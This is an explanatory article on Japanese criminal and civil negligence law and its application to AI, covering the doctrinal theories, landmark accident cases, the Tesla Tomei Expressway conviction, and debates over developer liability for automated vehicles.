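# How Japanese negligence law applies to AI

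## What does negligence mean in Japanese law?

Negligence (*kashitsu*) in Japanese law is the breach of two linked duties: to foresee a harm that a person in the actor's position could have foreseen, and to take suitable measures against it where such measures exist. Both duties apply in criminal law, where a breach that kills or injures someone can lead to prison, and in civil law, where it leads to compensation. This matters for AI because both duties presuppose a human who could have foreseen the harm and acted in time, and an AI system can do damage when it is hard to identify such a person. Japanese scholars have disagreed since the Second World War about which duty is the core of negligence, and the courts have mostly declined to choose.

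### Two duties, two offences

Negligence is generally not a crime in Japan, because Article 38 of the Penal Code lets courts punish an act done without criminal intent only where a statute specifically provides for it, as Ikeda (池田) notes in *刑事過失責任が問われる根拠*. Article 211 of the Penal Code punishes anyone, such as a surgeon, factory manager or company president, who causes death or injury by neglecting the care that their work requires. It also covers gross negligence, and the maximum penalty is five years' imprisonment or a fine of one million yen. Drivers fall under Article 5 of the vehicle offences act, which covers anyone who causes death or injury by neglecting the care needed in driving a motor vehicle. The maximum fine is the same, but the maximum prison term is seven years, and the court may waive punishment if the injury is slight.

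Imai (今井, 2024) explains how the duties in negligence relate to each other in *過失犯に関する判例の概要*, a survey of the case law for a working group of Japan's Digital Agency. Someone who foresees a death and goes ahead anyway commits an intentional crime, while negligence covers someone who causes a death without foreseeing it. If the harm was foreseeable (*yoken kanosei*), the person had a duty to foresee it. If it was also avoidable, they had a duty to avoid it (*kekka kaihi gimu*). A person can breach either duty, by not seeing the danger or by seeing it and doing too little.

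Avoidability can decide a case on its own. In a 1992 case that Imai summarises, a motorist driving at night at about 40 km/h saw an unlit car coming the wrong way in the same lane, 7.9 metres away. The oncoming driver died. Two courts convicted the motorist for not watching the road. The Supreme Court acquitted the motorist because even an attentive driver could not have predicted the other car's path in time to be sure of avoiding a collision.

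### Four theories

Japanese criminal lawyers analyse an offence in three stages. They ask whether the act fits the statutory definition, whether it was wrongful, and whether the actor was to blame for it. Much of the theoretical debate about negligence is over which stage it belongs to.

The old negligence theory treats negligence as part of blame. It defines negligence as a state of mind, a failure to be alert enough to foresee the harm. As Okumura (奥村) explains in *過失行為と緊急行為*, a careless killing and a deliberate one are therefore treated alike in the first two stages of analysis and differ only when the court considers the actor's state of mind. The theory relies heavily on foreseeability to separate the blameworthy from the unlucky, which is a weakness because a motorist can always foresee that somebody might get hurt.

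The modified old theory still centres on foreseeability, but it also requires that the act itself carried a substantial danger of the result. Someone whose act did not carry that danger has committed no offence, even if they could have foreseen the result.

The new negligence theory (*shin-kashitsu-ron*) moves negligence into the stage of wrongfulness and treats it as bad conduct, namely a failure to take the measures needed to avoid the result. Maeda (前田, 2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, traces the theory to post-war economic growth and above all to motor traffic, which was too useful for every accident to be treated as a crime. Its supporters set the required measures fairly low and held that a person who had taken them was not negligent. Yang (杨, 2023) stresses in *过失犯的结果回避可能性* that this holds even if the harm was foreseeable. The duty to take the measures still arises only if the harm was foreseeable.

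From the mid-1960s, there was pressure to widen liability instead. Industrial pollution and contaminated food and medicines had injured large numbers of people, and the companies could often say that nobody had known of the particular danger. The criminal law scholar Hideo Fujiki proposed the apprehension theory in response. Like the new theory, it treats negligence as a failure to take measures, but it requires much less foreseeability. A vague sense that some danger cannot be ruled out is enough to trigger the duty to take them. The theory's founding case was the Morinaga arsenic milk poisoning of 1955.

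Shi (史, 2025) reconstructs that case in *危惧感説の再検討*. A Tokushima factory run by the dairy company Morinaga added disodium phosphate to its milk powder to make it dissolve better. The factory bought an industrial grade of the chemical from a local dealer. After nine sound deliveries, the dealer began supplying a cheap imitation under the same name. It was recrystallised from the waste of alumina production and contained a large amount of arsenic. Nobody at the factory tested it. According to Shi, 49 infants died and 725 were injured.

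Prosecutors charged the factory manager and the production chief. In 1963 the Tokushima District Court acquitted both, reasoning that they could not have foreseen a counterfeit and had good grounds to trust the dealer. The Takamatsu High Court reversed in 1966. It accepted that genuine industrial phosphate, even made under the worst conditions, did not contain harmful amounts of arsenic. But it reasoned that sellers sometimes deliver the wrong goods, and that an ordinary person would hesitate to eat something not made as food. The factory could also have avoided the danger very easily by ordering a guaranteed grade or running a simple chemical test. On remand in 1973 the District Court sentenced the production chief alone to three years' imprisonment. It held that a danger need only be foreseeable enough to make it reasonable to impose some burden of prevention, and that unease about an unspecified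 danger was enough.

Fujiki said that the 1966 judgment in the case had given him the idea for his theory, and that the 1973 court had adopted the main part of his argument almost word for word. In 1957 he had held nearly the opposite view. He thought then that knowing gunpowder can explode was not enough to make the person storing it negligent. That person also had to be able to foresee something that would set it off.

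By the 1970s his main concern was "unknown danger", the kind that comes with new drugs, new building methods or new fishing grounds. He argued that people who venture into such fields are aware that they do not know what may happen, and should therefore take precautions. But he limited this duty. If someone serves a new species of fish without first testing it on a cat, and a diner falls ill, the person who served it is negligent if the cat would have shown the poison, but not if even a test on a monkey would have missed it.

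Critics have objected to the threshold since at least 1977, when Maeda argued that hardly any activity in modern society is free of unease, so the test excludes almost nothing. Shi criticizes the balance that was supposed to keep the theory fair, under which weak foresight brings only a light duty. The 1973 judgment and Fujiki both state this balance but add that the duty grows heavier when the possible harm is grave. A company may then owe heavy precautions based on very weak foresight, which is the result the balance was meant to prevent. In Morinaga, the foresight was clearly weak, because the only foreseeable event was a mistaken delivery, which is far removed from the poisoning of infants. The theory also has defenders, some of whom would fix it by requiring that the unease be about a risk to life or health.

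The four theories can lead to different results in the same case. Suppose a chef serves a notoriously toxic species of fish after removing the dangerous organs exactly as the trade's rules require, but a trace of poison remains and kills the diner. Under the old theory, the chef could be found negligent, since anyone who serves such a fish can foresee a poisoning. Under the modified old theory, the chef might not be negligent, because fish prepared by the rules may not carry a substantial danger of death. Under the new theory, the chef is not negligent because he did what a careful chef does. The apprehension theory could support either result, because with a life at stake a court might require a margin of safety beyond the rules.

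If the fish is instead a species that nobody has eaten before and that resembles no poisonous fish, the chef is acquitted under both versions of the old theory, because nothing suggested poison. The new theory in its usual form also leads to acquittal. The chef is guilty only under the apprehension theory, and then only if a cheap test would have revealed the poison.

### How courts decide without a theory

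Japanese courts do not adopt any of these theories. Imai says the courts start from the harm and work backwards, asking whether the defendant could have avoided it, whether the failure to do so caused it, and whether it was foreseeable. The answers depend on the facts, and Imai doubts that anyone could write a general test into a statute. Maeda argues that the theories merely tracked changes in what the public thought deserved punishment, while the courts weighed the value of the activity, how serious and how foreseeable the possible harm was, and how much prevention people expected.

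The courts have nonetheless ruled on how much foresight negligence requires. In a 1976 case about an accident with an electric scalpel at Hokkaido University, the Sapporo High Court expressly rejected the apprehension theory. It held that general unease with no specific content is not enough. The defendant must have been able to foresee the particular kind of result specified in the offence and the basic part of the causal sequence leading to it. The test is whether an ordinary person in the defendant's situation could have foreseen these things.

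The "basic part" does not include every detail of what happened. An electrical contractor working in a railway tunnel failed to fit one of two types of earthing plate to a cable joint. Stray current slowly burned a conducting path through the joint, and the tunnel caught fire. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that being able to foresee a fire was enough, and that the contractor need not have been able to foresee the burned path. The decision is reproduced by Nakayama (中山, 2023) in *鉄道トンネル内における電力ケーブルの接続工事を施工した業者につきトンネル内での火災発生の予見可能性が認められた事例*.

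The defendant need not foresee a particular victim either. In the Supreme Court's truck-bed decision of 1989, a man drove a small truck at about 65 km/h on a road with a limit of 30, panicked at an oncoming vehicle, lost control and hit a signal pole. Two people riding in the cargo bed died. The courts could not establish that he knew they were there. The Supreme Court still upheld the conviction, because anyone driving so recklessly could recognise that it might lead to an accident causing death or injury. Imai suggests that the court started from the duty it wanted to impose, a duty not to crash, and described the foreseeable result broadly enough ("someone who might be in the vehicle") to support it. On this reading, foreseeability is elastic, but the court did not stretch it without limit. Speeding endangers whoever is in the vehicle, so the deaths were of the kind that made the driving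 dangerous.

Company executives have fared better in court than the truck driver did. On 25 April 2005 a commuter train on JR West's Fukuchiyama line entered a curve at about 115 km/h, against a limit of 70, and derailed, killing 106 passengers and injuring 493. Prosecutors declined to charge three successive presidents of the company, but a citizens' review panel twice voted for indictment, which forced a trial, as Maeda recounts in *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性* (2017). The presidents were charged with failing to order an automatic braking system for the curve, whose radius the company had cut from 600 to 304 metres.

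The Supreme Court upheld their acquittal on 12 June 2017. The law did not then require such systems on curves, most railways had not fitted them, and JR West had more than 2,000 curves of similar tightness. The presidents had been given no reason to see this one as especially dangerous. The court rejected the prosecuting lawyers' argument that it was enough to know that a train will derail if its driver goes far too fast. Justice Yoshinobu Onuki wrote in a separate opinion that this standard would have required the presidents to equip a vast number of curves at once, under threat of punishment. He wrote that how much foreseeability is enough depends on the duty in question.

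Managers can still be convicted, however. The Tokyo High Court's judgment of 22 May 2026 upheld prison terms under Article 211 for the president and the operations manager of a bus company. One of its coaches had run out of control on a mountain descent near Karuizawa in 2016, killing 15 people including the driver. Both defendants knew that the driver had little recent experience of large buses. The manager sent him out without testing or training him, and the president allowed this even though government inspectors had already faulted the company's safety management. The case differs from JR West because the warning was more specific. It concerned one driver and a skill he might lack, and a test drive would have been a modest precaution.

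The prosecution of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) executives over the Fukushima nuclear accident raised the same problem on the largest scale. It was the only criminal trial to come out of the accident, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025). The charge covered the deaths of 44 people after the evacuation and injuries to 13 people in the explosions. In 2008 a TEPCO affiliate had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima plant, where the main buildings stood on ground 10 metres high. The affiliate based its calculation on a 2002 assessment in which a government earthquake body concluded that a great tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench.

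The Supreme Court's decision of 5 March 2025 made the acquittals final. The earthquake body had rated the assessment's reliability as low, and neither nuclear regulators nor local governments had fully adopted it. The lower courts could therefore reasonably find that it did not convey a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. They had also judged foreseeability against a single precaution, shutting the plant down, because the prosecuting lawyers had not proved that a sea wall or other works would have been finished in time. A shutdown was a drastic step for a utility with a legal duty to supply electricity, so it required correspondingly strong foresight.

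Commentators disagree about whether courts should reason in that order. In a criticism of the trial judgment that Shi reports, the scholar Nobuhiko Furukawa argues that one must first establish what was foreseeable and then ask which measures it justified. Starting from the most burdensome measure makes acquittal more likely. Shi replies that the two inquiries are circular and that the order made no difference to this outcome. Justice Koichi Kusano's separate opinion raises a more practical problem, the choice of charge. TEPCO did not report the 2008 calculation to the government for more than two years and ten months, until four days before the tsunami. Kusano thought that prosecutors might have built a case on that failure, since a prompt report could have led to a government order for protective works and to the reactors being stopped in time. Reporting a calculation takes little effort,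 so a duty to report it might have required much less foresight.

Maeda takes the TEPCO ruling as confirmation that unease alone is not enough for criminal negligence. Fujiki's apprehension theory, which held that it was, has clearly lost on this point. But Fujiki also argued that the foresight required depends on how burdensome the precaution is, and courts now apply that principle more consistently than he did.

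### Relying on other people

A person may rely on others to behave properly unless there is reason not to. This principle of trust came from German law, and Japanese courts adopted it in the 1960s as car ownership spread. The Supreme Court decided the leading case on 20 December 1966. A motorist turning right at a junction without traffic signals stalled in the middle of the road, then restarted and moved forward at about 5 km/h. A vehicle coming from the right illegally tried to cut across in front, and the two collided. The court held that the motorist could expect other drivers to obey the law and avoid a collision, and had no duty to look out for one who would not.

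The reliance has to be reasonable. In 2004 the court refused to apply the principle to a driver who turned across oncoming traffic because his own light had turned red and he assumed the oncoming light had too. The signals were staggered, and the motorcyclist he hit had a green light. Trusting the supplier did not excuse the production chief in the Morinaga case either. The 1973 court held that a food maker stands as a guarantor to its customers and may not pass the risk of a bad supplier on to them. Imai observes that judges now seldom cite the principle as a separate ground and instead treat it as part of foreseeability and avoidability.

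### Negligence in civil law

Article 709 of the Civil Code requires anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another's rights or legally protected interests to compensate for the damage. Civil courts use the same two elements of negligence, which are whether the person could have foreseen the danger and whether they should have acted to prevent it. *What Can We Learn from the Okawa Elementary School Tsunami Litigation?* (Steffek and Sumida, 2025) illustrates them with a 2006 Supreme Court judgment. During a high school football competition in 1996, a coach let a match continue in a thunderstorm, and lightning struck and badly injured a player. The lower courts rejected the claim, but the Supreme Court reversed them. It held that a person leading a team could have foreseen the danger, and should have stopped the match and got the players off the field.

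Criminal law punishes a person for a wrong, while civil law decides who bears a loss. In a prosecution, every element must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case the injured party has to prove the negligence, as Harada (原田) notes in *幼稚園・保育所事故における「過失」の検討*, but only to a high degree of probability, which is less than the criminal standard but more than a bare balance of likelihood. Civil courts can also find an organisation negligent without relying on the fault of one individual. After 74 children of Okawa Elementary School died in the 2011 tsunami, the Sendai High Court awarded damages to bereaved families for "organisational negligence", without resting the case on what one particular teacher should have foreseen, and the judgment became final in 2019.

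The TEPCO executives faced both criminal and civil proceedings over much the same evidence. Shareholders sued former directors on the company's behalf, under company law rather than Article 709, and the main dispute was again whether the 2002 earthquake assessment was reliable enough to require action. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court held that it was and ordered the directors to pay damages. Maeda considers that ruling compatible with the criminal acquittals, because a finding can justify compensation without justifying punishment. The Tokyo High Court later overturned the award and dismissed the shareholders' claims.

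## When is a driver or supervisor criminally at fault for what an automated system did?

While a system only assists, Japanese courts treat the person at the wheel as the driver, and a driver who stops paying attention can be guilty even if the system then malfunctions. Once the law allows a system to drive without human attention, the driving offence becomes less applicable, and liability depends on what the people still involved had a duty to do.

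Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the human drives while the system helps with steering and speed. At level 3 the system drives but may signal the human to take over. At level 4 it can drive without a human within set conditions, such as a fixed route, and at level 5 it can do so anywhere.

### The Tomei Expressway crash

On the afternoon of 29 April 2018, a motorcyclist on the Tomei Expressway ran into a van that had braked for a traffic jam. Other riders from the same group stopped to help. About nine minutes later, a Tesla Model X hit one of their parked motorcycles, which flew into the people beside it. The car then ran over one rider, who died. Two others were injured. The Tesla's driver was asleep while a level 2 system kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed.

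Prosecutors charged the driver under Article 5 of the vehicle offences act. *自動運転車による事故と刑事責任* (Imai, 2021) recounts that the driver admitted dozing but denied negligence and causation. The defence argued that the decisive cause was the system's sudden failure to detect the vehicles ahead after about five minutes of safe driving. The car's data partly supported this argument. When the vehicle in front changed lanes, the Tesla was travelling at only about 13 km/h, but it sped up towards the stationary motorcycle and reached about 38 km/h.

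The Yokohama District Court convicted the driver in March 2020 and imposed three years' imprisonment, suspended for five years. The judgment is final.

The court placed the negligence at about 2:44 pm, five minutes before the crash, when the driver became too sleepy to watch the road. From then on the driver had a duty to stop driving. Prosecutors had mainly argued for about 2:37, but the court found that the driver was only slightly drowsy then and later chatted with a passenger. After 2:44, the driver passed several emergency bays before the crash site and could have rested in one or let a passenger take over.

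Foreseeability did not require the driver to predict this particular malfunction. The court reasoned that any assistance system will sometimes encounter something it cannot handle, such as a car cutting in, a burst tyre or fallen cargo. The driver had understood the manual's instruction to watch the road at all times. The court accepted that the driver may have believed the system could stop the car before an obstacle, but found that the driver also knew it might not react properly.

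The court found that the crash was avoidable, because an attentive driver would have noticed the odd acceleration and could have stopped in time by braking hard at least 19 metres from the motorcycle. It accepted that the system had behaved in a way its designers did not intend, and that the crash might not have been so serious without the acceleration. Neither fact broke the causal link, because the duty to stop driving existed to guard against the system failing while the driver slept.

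A court had also convicted a driver who was using simpler technology. In October 2016, a lorry driver using cruise control at about 80 km/h became lost in thought, drifted partly onto the hard shoulder and hit a broken-down coach, killing two of its crew. In a published judgment, the court treated the case as an ordinary failure to watch the road and sentenced the driver to two years' imprisonment.

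### Sleep or malfunction?

Imai objects that the Yokohama court never properly tested whether the sleep or the malfunction caused the death, and would have used Bayes' theorem, a rule for calculating how likely a suspected cause is given what happened.

In one of Imai's worked examples, the driver has a 40% chance of being asleep and the system a 20% chance of malfunctioning. The chance of sudden acceleration is 8% with neither, 65% with sleep alone, 88% with a malfunction alone and 95% with both. The chance of a death is 90% if the car accelerates and 10% if it does not. Then:

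P(asleep | death) = P(asleep and death) / P(death) = 0.2672 / 0.4424 ≈ 0.60

Imai would accept this as causation. With starting probabilities of 25% and 15%, and a slightly higher chance that a malfunction alone causes acceleration, Imai gets about 53% and concludes there is reasonable doubt. That figure is in fact the probability of sleep given the acceleration. The probability of sleep given the death is about 45%, which would strengthen the doubt.

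The inputs are invented, as Imai says. A more serious problem is that Bayes' theorem can show how likely it is that something happened, but it cannot divide responsibility between two things that both happened. Everyone at the trial agreed that the driver was asleep and that the car accelerated. The two causes also do not have to be weighed against each other, since a driver has to keep watch partly because systems fail. Imai argues more persuasively that a court that first identifies the driver's conduct as the danger, and then asks whether that danger came true, may not look hard enough at the other cause.

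### What should a user have noticed?

Hihara (日原, 2022), in *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（⚒)*, has a different criticism, that the court described the driver's duty too generally, as a duty not to drive while falling asleep. Hihara thinks the duty that mattered was to brake hard on noticing that the system was behaving abnormally. In Hihara's view, foreseeability was not the problem, because the railway tunnel fire case established that a defendant does not have to understand the mechanism of a failure.

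On that description, the question is when a person using the system would notice the danger. This driver's car had always stopped gently and with room to spare. The defence argued that a driver used to this senses danger only once the car is too close to stop with its usual gentle braking, which is later than in an ordinary car. The court did not accept this. Hihara thinks the court should have given the argument some weight when it assessed avoidability, and also criticises the sentence for ignoring the malfunction.

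Hihara concedes that falling asleep was enough to make this driver negligent. The criticism matters more for a driver who was awake but reacted a second or two late because the system had always worked before. Hihara's doctoral thesis, *AI の利活用における刑法上の諸問題*, concludes that level 2 drivers should not have the same duties as ordinary drivers.

The next part of the study, *AIの利活用における刑法上の諸問題（⚓)* (2022), extends this to people who use other AI products. They should follow the maker's instructions, monitor the product and report suspicious behaviour. Hihara would not require special vigilance beyond that, because most users lack the technical knowledge. If a care robot runs over and kills someone, the person receiving care is unlikely to be negligent, since they probably could not have prevented the accident. The robot's operator could be negligent if they failed to monitor it as the maker instructed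 and that failure caused the death. An owner who lends out an automated car must maintain it and explain how to use it, but may not be liable if the borrower was forbidden to use the car because of its known faults and took it anyway.

Hihara does not accept unpredictability as a general excuse, because a zoo manager who releases a tiger cannot plead that nobody can control it. But Hihara warns that if courts treat every unpredictable movement of an AI product as foreseeable, they will find users negligent almost whenever something goes wrong. The apprehension theory has the same weakness.

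### Can anyone stay alert?

A committee of the Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan studied the Tesla crash and then held a mock trial at Meiji University on 20 December 2022 to test whether evidence about the limits of human attention would change who was responsible. Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues (北﨑, 赤松, 2023) describe the trial in *「自動運転HMI委員会」 レベル2運転自動化システムの仮想事故に対する模擬裁判の実施報告*. The case was a civil claim by an injured driver against the maker and the dealer, so it does not show how a criminal court would rule.

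In the hypothetical accident, a driver had been using a level 2 system for about two hours and had begun to feel sleepy. The car was following a lorry at 80 km/h, with its cruising speed set to 120 km/h. The lorry suddenly changed lanes, revealing an object on the road. The car accelerated, and the driver braked, swerved and overturned.

An expert in human factors testified that monitoring demands so little that people become less alert, and that they miss more after about 30 minutes. Drivers who repeatedly see a system detect other vehicles tend to assume it can detect any obstacle. The unexpected acceleration may also have startled the driver into steering too sharply.

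The mock court accepted that loss of alertness is well established but held that it did not reduce the driver's duty. It found no defect in the car's design, which met the safety standards, but found that the maker and dealer had not adequately explained the system's limits. It assigned 60% of the responsibility to the driver and 40% to the maker and dealer, who had to pay 16 million yen of the 40 million claimed.

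The expert evidence supports a serious objection to convicting level 2 drivers. Negligence requires that the person could have done better, but if nobody can watch a machine for hours without their attention drifting, nobody can meet a duty of constant attention. The Yokohama judgment suggests in reply that the duty arises earlier, while the driver still has a choice. A driver who feels sleepy can pull over, and one who knows that monitoring is tiring can take breaks or switch the system off.

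This reply works well for sleepiness, which people usually notice, but less well for drivers whose attention fades without their noticing or who react badly to a sudden surge of speed. Their only earlier choice may have been to switch the system on, and it would be odd to punish them for using a lawful product as its maker intended. Hihara also finds it hard to treat switching the system on as the offence, and looks instead at the user's failure to prevent the harm.

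### Level 3 and the handover

Imai (2023), a memo for the Digital Agency's working group, treats level 3 as level 4 before the handover and level 2 after it. The person in the driver's seat is therefore a passenger until the handover, and then takes on a driver's duties. If someone dies before the handover because of events that no human judgment could influence, the person in the driver's seat has neither caused the death nor been negligent. Imai's 2021 article notes that the engineering standard does not require a level 3 occupant to watch the road, although lawmakers could impose that duty to maintain public trust.

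Hihara instead treats the level 3 user as a driver throughout, because the Road Traffic Act does, so Article 5 can still apply even to a crash before the handover. The user must follow the system's conditions of use and, indirectly, be ready to take over. Hihara wants lawmakers to state the duty to take over expressly. The specific rules on distraction cover phone calls and screens but not books, so only the general duty to drive safely applies to a driver who is reading a book.

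The two accounts lead to a similar result when the system gives the driver only seconds to respond. As in the 1992 case of the unlit car, the driver is not negligent if even an attentive person could not have prevented the crash in the time left. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning in 2003 to a motorist who entered a junction on a flashing yellow signal and collided with a speeding car. Slowing to 10 or 15 km/h might not have been enough to avoid the crash, because it takes time to see a car, recognise the danger and brake. A level 3 driver may need even longer, because they must first work out what is happening on the road.

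A driver who was asleep when the system asked them to take over has a weaker defense. Prosecutors could argue that the driver was negligent before the handover, by failing to stay ready, much as the Yokohama court found that the negligence came before the crash. They would still have to prove that a driver who was ready could have prevented the harm.

### Who is left at level 4?

At level 4, the Road Traffic Act requires a permit for "specified automated operation". The operator must follow a plan and appoint people to supervise the vehicle and deal with accidents. The Act does not count this as driving, so Hihara concludes that Article 5 cannot apply to these people. Prosecutors would have to use Article 211, which has a lower maximum sentence, or the lesser offence of causing death or injury by simple negligence. Imai leaves open the possibility that a court might still find a remote supervisor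 to be the driver, most likely if the supervisor had taken over the steering.

An ordinary passenger is unlikely to be liable, because they have no duty to watch the road and usually no means of intervening. A supervisor's fault would usually be an omission, such as ignoring an alarm or failing to order a stop. Criminal law punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act. Imai says that courts usually base such a duty on the person's position, their earlier conduct that created the danger, or their exclusive control of the situation.

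Hihara would use the supervisor's tasks under the Road Traffic Act as a guide to what care requires. The Act sets no penalty for neglecting those tasks as such, but it sets a penalty of up to five years' imprisonment for failing to take the required steps after an accident that kills or injures someone.

The supervisor must also have been able to foresee the harm and prevent it. A supervisor who ignored a warning that left enough time to stop the vehicle could be negligent, but one whose screen showed nothing wrong until impact probably could not. Managers might also be liable for giving a supervisor too little training, as the bus company's managers were after the Karuizawa crash.

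Hihara extends the analysis to the staff of companies that supply maps and live traffic data, since an error in that data could send a vehicle into danger. The staff might foresee that an error could kill, but it is unclear how much monitoring the law requires of them. Hihara wants legislation to settle this before courts widen the duty case by case.

### Recent accidents

Japanese police first referred an automatic-braking accident to prosecutors in April 2017, according to Nezu (根津, 2021) in *AI技術を巡る刑法的問題の概説と解決の試み*. No prosecution over automated driving in 2025 or 2026 is widely known, but accidents have raised the same questions about who is criminally at fault.

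On 29 August 2025, a level 2 bus on a Tokyo government trial hit a roadside tree in Hachioji, slightly injuring three passengers. The Machine Record's *A Level 2 autonomous bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial* gives the city government's explanation. A software defect made the bus swerve sharply left to return to a target position from 22 seconds earlier. The limiter on sharp steering did not act because the bus was moving too slowly, at about 20 km/h. If whoever was at the wheel were prosecuted, much would depend on whether an attentive person could have corrected the swerve in time.

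The other accident happened in April 2026 in Yahiko, a village in Niigata Prefecture. The operator of the village's autonomous bus switched to manual driving, and the bus mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians. Because a human had taken control, the operator would most naturally be charged under Article 5. According to The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026*, a draft report from the village's review committee in November 2026 also criticised the people who ran the service for inadequate risk assessment, too little training in manual intervention and an unclear division of roles with the contractor. The committee also noted two earlier accidents that the service had caused. Such criticism does not establish criminal negligence, but the earlier accidents would make it harder for managers to argue that they could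 not have foreseen another.

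## Can developers be punished for AI behaviour they did not predict?

Developers can be guilty of negligence over AI behaviour they did not predict, because liability under Japanese law depends on what they could have foreseen. Where a vehicle has no driver, prosecutors would charge them with professional negligence under Article 211. The case is strongest against developers who knew of a danger and did not correct it, and much weaker when a properly tested system does something harmful for the first time.

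The hard question is how precisely the developer must have been able to foresee the accident. In October 2023, a car in the United States hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi, which then dragged them about six metres while pulling over. Developers would almost never be negligent if they had to foresee that exact sequence, but they would almost always be negligent if they only had to foresee that the taxi would injure somebody some day.

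Japanese courts require more than general unease about a possible accident, but a defendant need not have foreseen its exact mechanism. In February 2024, a justice ministry official confirmed to a Digital Agency (デジタル庁) working group that case law requires concrete foreseeability (*AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第3回) 議事録*, 2024, minutes of the third meeting). But a court can still describe the taxi accident narrowly, as a pedestrian thrown from another car, or more broadly, as a vehicle moving off after a collision without checking where the victim is. Developers could much more easily have foreseen the accident under the broader description.

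### Foreseeing accidents from a desk

When a human driver hits someone, a court asks what the driver could have noticed and understood in the last few seconds. The limits of human perception keep this fairly narrow. The working group's May 2024 report argues that this limit largely disappears with automated driving, because courts would normally judge foreseeability at the time the program was designed. Designers have time to imagine and study accidents, so they could foresee a very wide range of scenarios, including ones that might surprise a driver, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

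Liability therefore depends more on whether the accident could have been avoided. The group accepts that a developer is not criminally liable for a foreseeable accident that nobody could have prevented, although the vehicle should still brake to reduce the harm. But more time to plan makes more accidents avoidable, since the designers could make the car crawl past every parked van. The law therefore has to set how much caution it requires from a vehicle that must also be useful.

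Machine learning also makes the car's response harder to predict. The group notes that developers long used it mainly to recognise objects and wrote rules by hand for what the car did next, but that some now use it for decisions and control too. The developers of such a car may foresee the child behind the van and still not know how the car will respond. Extra time at the design stage helps them foresee situations more than it helps them predict the car's responses, although testing can reveal some of the odd ones.

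### Imai's expected-loss test

The group's chair, Kozuka (小塚), asked Imai how a programmer could foresee a particular accident, and whether the truck-bed decision of 1989 made this unnecessary. In a written answer, Imai starts from the purpose of criminal law, which is to give people an incentive to prevent harm. The programmer should:

1. list the types of accident particular to automated vehicles, using the data available at the time, and estimate the probability of each;
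2. put a value on the resulting injuries and multiply it by the probability, which gives the expected loss;
3. program measures sufficient to prevent that expected loss.

For example, if an injury would cost 100 million yen, the expected loss is 5 million yen at a 5% risk and 15 million yen at a 15% risk.

Imai applies the test to a case in which a car's programmer estimates a 5% risk of injury on a road and builds in safety measures for that level of risk. By the time the car is in use, the risk has risen to 15%, and someone is hurt. Imai thinks the 1989 decision could lead to a conviction, and that this would be unjust. Imai would treat the injury as unforeseeable because the programmer dealt with the loss that could be predicted from the data.

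As an exception, the developer may be negligent for not changing the program if it later becomes clear that the risk on the road has risen, and the change is possible and easy. The fault is then an omission after the programming, and the prosecution would have to show that the omission caused the injury.

The test may not show that the harm was unforeseeable, because a programmer who writes down a 5% risk of injury has foreseen an injury. If the estimate already covered the accident, the only plausible ground for acquittal is that the programmer did enough to address the risk. Even when the risk rises to 15%, the programmer may have foreseen that kind of accident and only failed to foresee how often it would hurt people. Imai came close to conceding this at the next meeting, describing the approach as one that starts from avoidability to measure foreseeability. The exchange is in the Digital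 Agency's *AI時代における自動運転車の社会的ルールの在り方検討サブワーキンググループ(第5回) 議事録* (2024).

The test makes better sense as a way to decide whether a developer has met the duty to avoid the result, which is how the new negligence theory would treat it. This matters because a finding that the harm was unforeseeable ends the case, whereas to find that the duty was met, the court must examine the developer's measures. Imai does not say how much of the risk a developer must remove, or how to weigh the cost of removing it. A 5% chance of injury would be intolerable on a single journey, and Imai does not specify the period the figure covers.

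This reading also makes the 1989 decision less threatening to developers. Imai objects that the decision revives an old doctrine that made wrongdoers responsible for everything that followed from their acts, and that this conflicts with the principle that people are to blame only for what they could have controlled. Kozuka nonetheless expected the courts to apply their present approach to programmers. But the truck driver in the 1989 case had breached his duty by driving at more than twice the speed limit. A programmer who took proper precautions has breached no duty, however broadly a court describes the foreseeable harm.

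### Starting from the duty

Takahashi (髙橋), a lawyer in the group who helped create the system that lets victims take part in criminal trials, would begin with the duty to avoid the result. Nobody can foresee every accident when writing a program, but Japan's Road Traffic Act and past court judgments show how accidents happen and what prevents them. Takahashi told the fifth meeting that an accident is foreseeable if the program breaks those rules, but that if the program follows them and someone is still hurt, the accident was unforeseeable and the developer is not liable.

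Takahashi thinks judges already reason this way, first deciding whether and how badly the defendant breached a duty, then finding or denying foreseeability to fit the result. The group noted in its report that courts take a broad view of foreseeability and convict when the breach is gross, but take a strict view and acquit when it is slight. The truck-bed case fits this pattern, as does the acquittal of the JR West presidents, who had broken no rule on braking systems.

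The approach gives engineers definite requirements to work from. The Act requires a vehicle approaching a crossing without signals to go slowly enough to stop, unless it is clear that nobody is about to cross. Takahashi showed the meeting a photograph of a crossing beside a hedge, with only the front wheel of a pram visible. A program that slows down only after it detects a pedestrian would break the rule there. Takahashi had also secretly watched a level 2 vehicle on a trial route reach a crossing without slowing down.

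But the Act does not settle everything. At some junctions without signals, whether a driver has to slow down depends in practice on whether their road is "clearly wider" than the one it meets. Takahashi reported that courts consider a road clearly wider if it is at least twice as wide as the other, but not if it is 1.5 times as wide or less, and that they disagree in between. Imai added that the Act protects traffic safety in general, so a breach is important evidence of negligence but does not prove it. Compliance does not rule out negligence either, and Imai warned the group against encouraging the "complete misunderstanding" that a company that follows an international standard cannot be negligent.

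The approach is also weakest for unpredicted behaviour, which is what makes AI difficult for negligence law. For example, a rule about crossings would not have required the robotaxi's developers to make it check for a person underneath before pulling over.

For that kind of problem, a better guide is the Mitsubishi wheel hub case, which Takahashi described at the third meeting. The hub joining a front wheel to the axle of a large Mitsubishi vehicle broke, and the wheel came off, killing a pedestrian and slightly injuring children. The company blamed poor maintenance, but the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Hubs were supposed to last as long as the vehicle, at least 16 had already broken, and the company had concealed the failures instead of recalling the vehicles. It had also not tested the hubs' durability. On Takahashi's reading of the case law, defendants cannot benefit from a lack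 of evidence that they caused by not testing.

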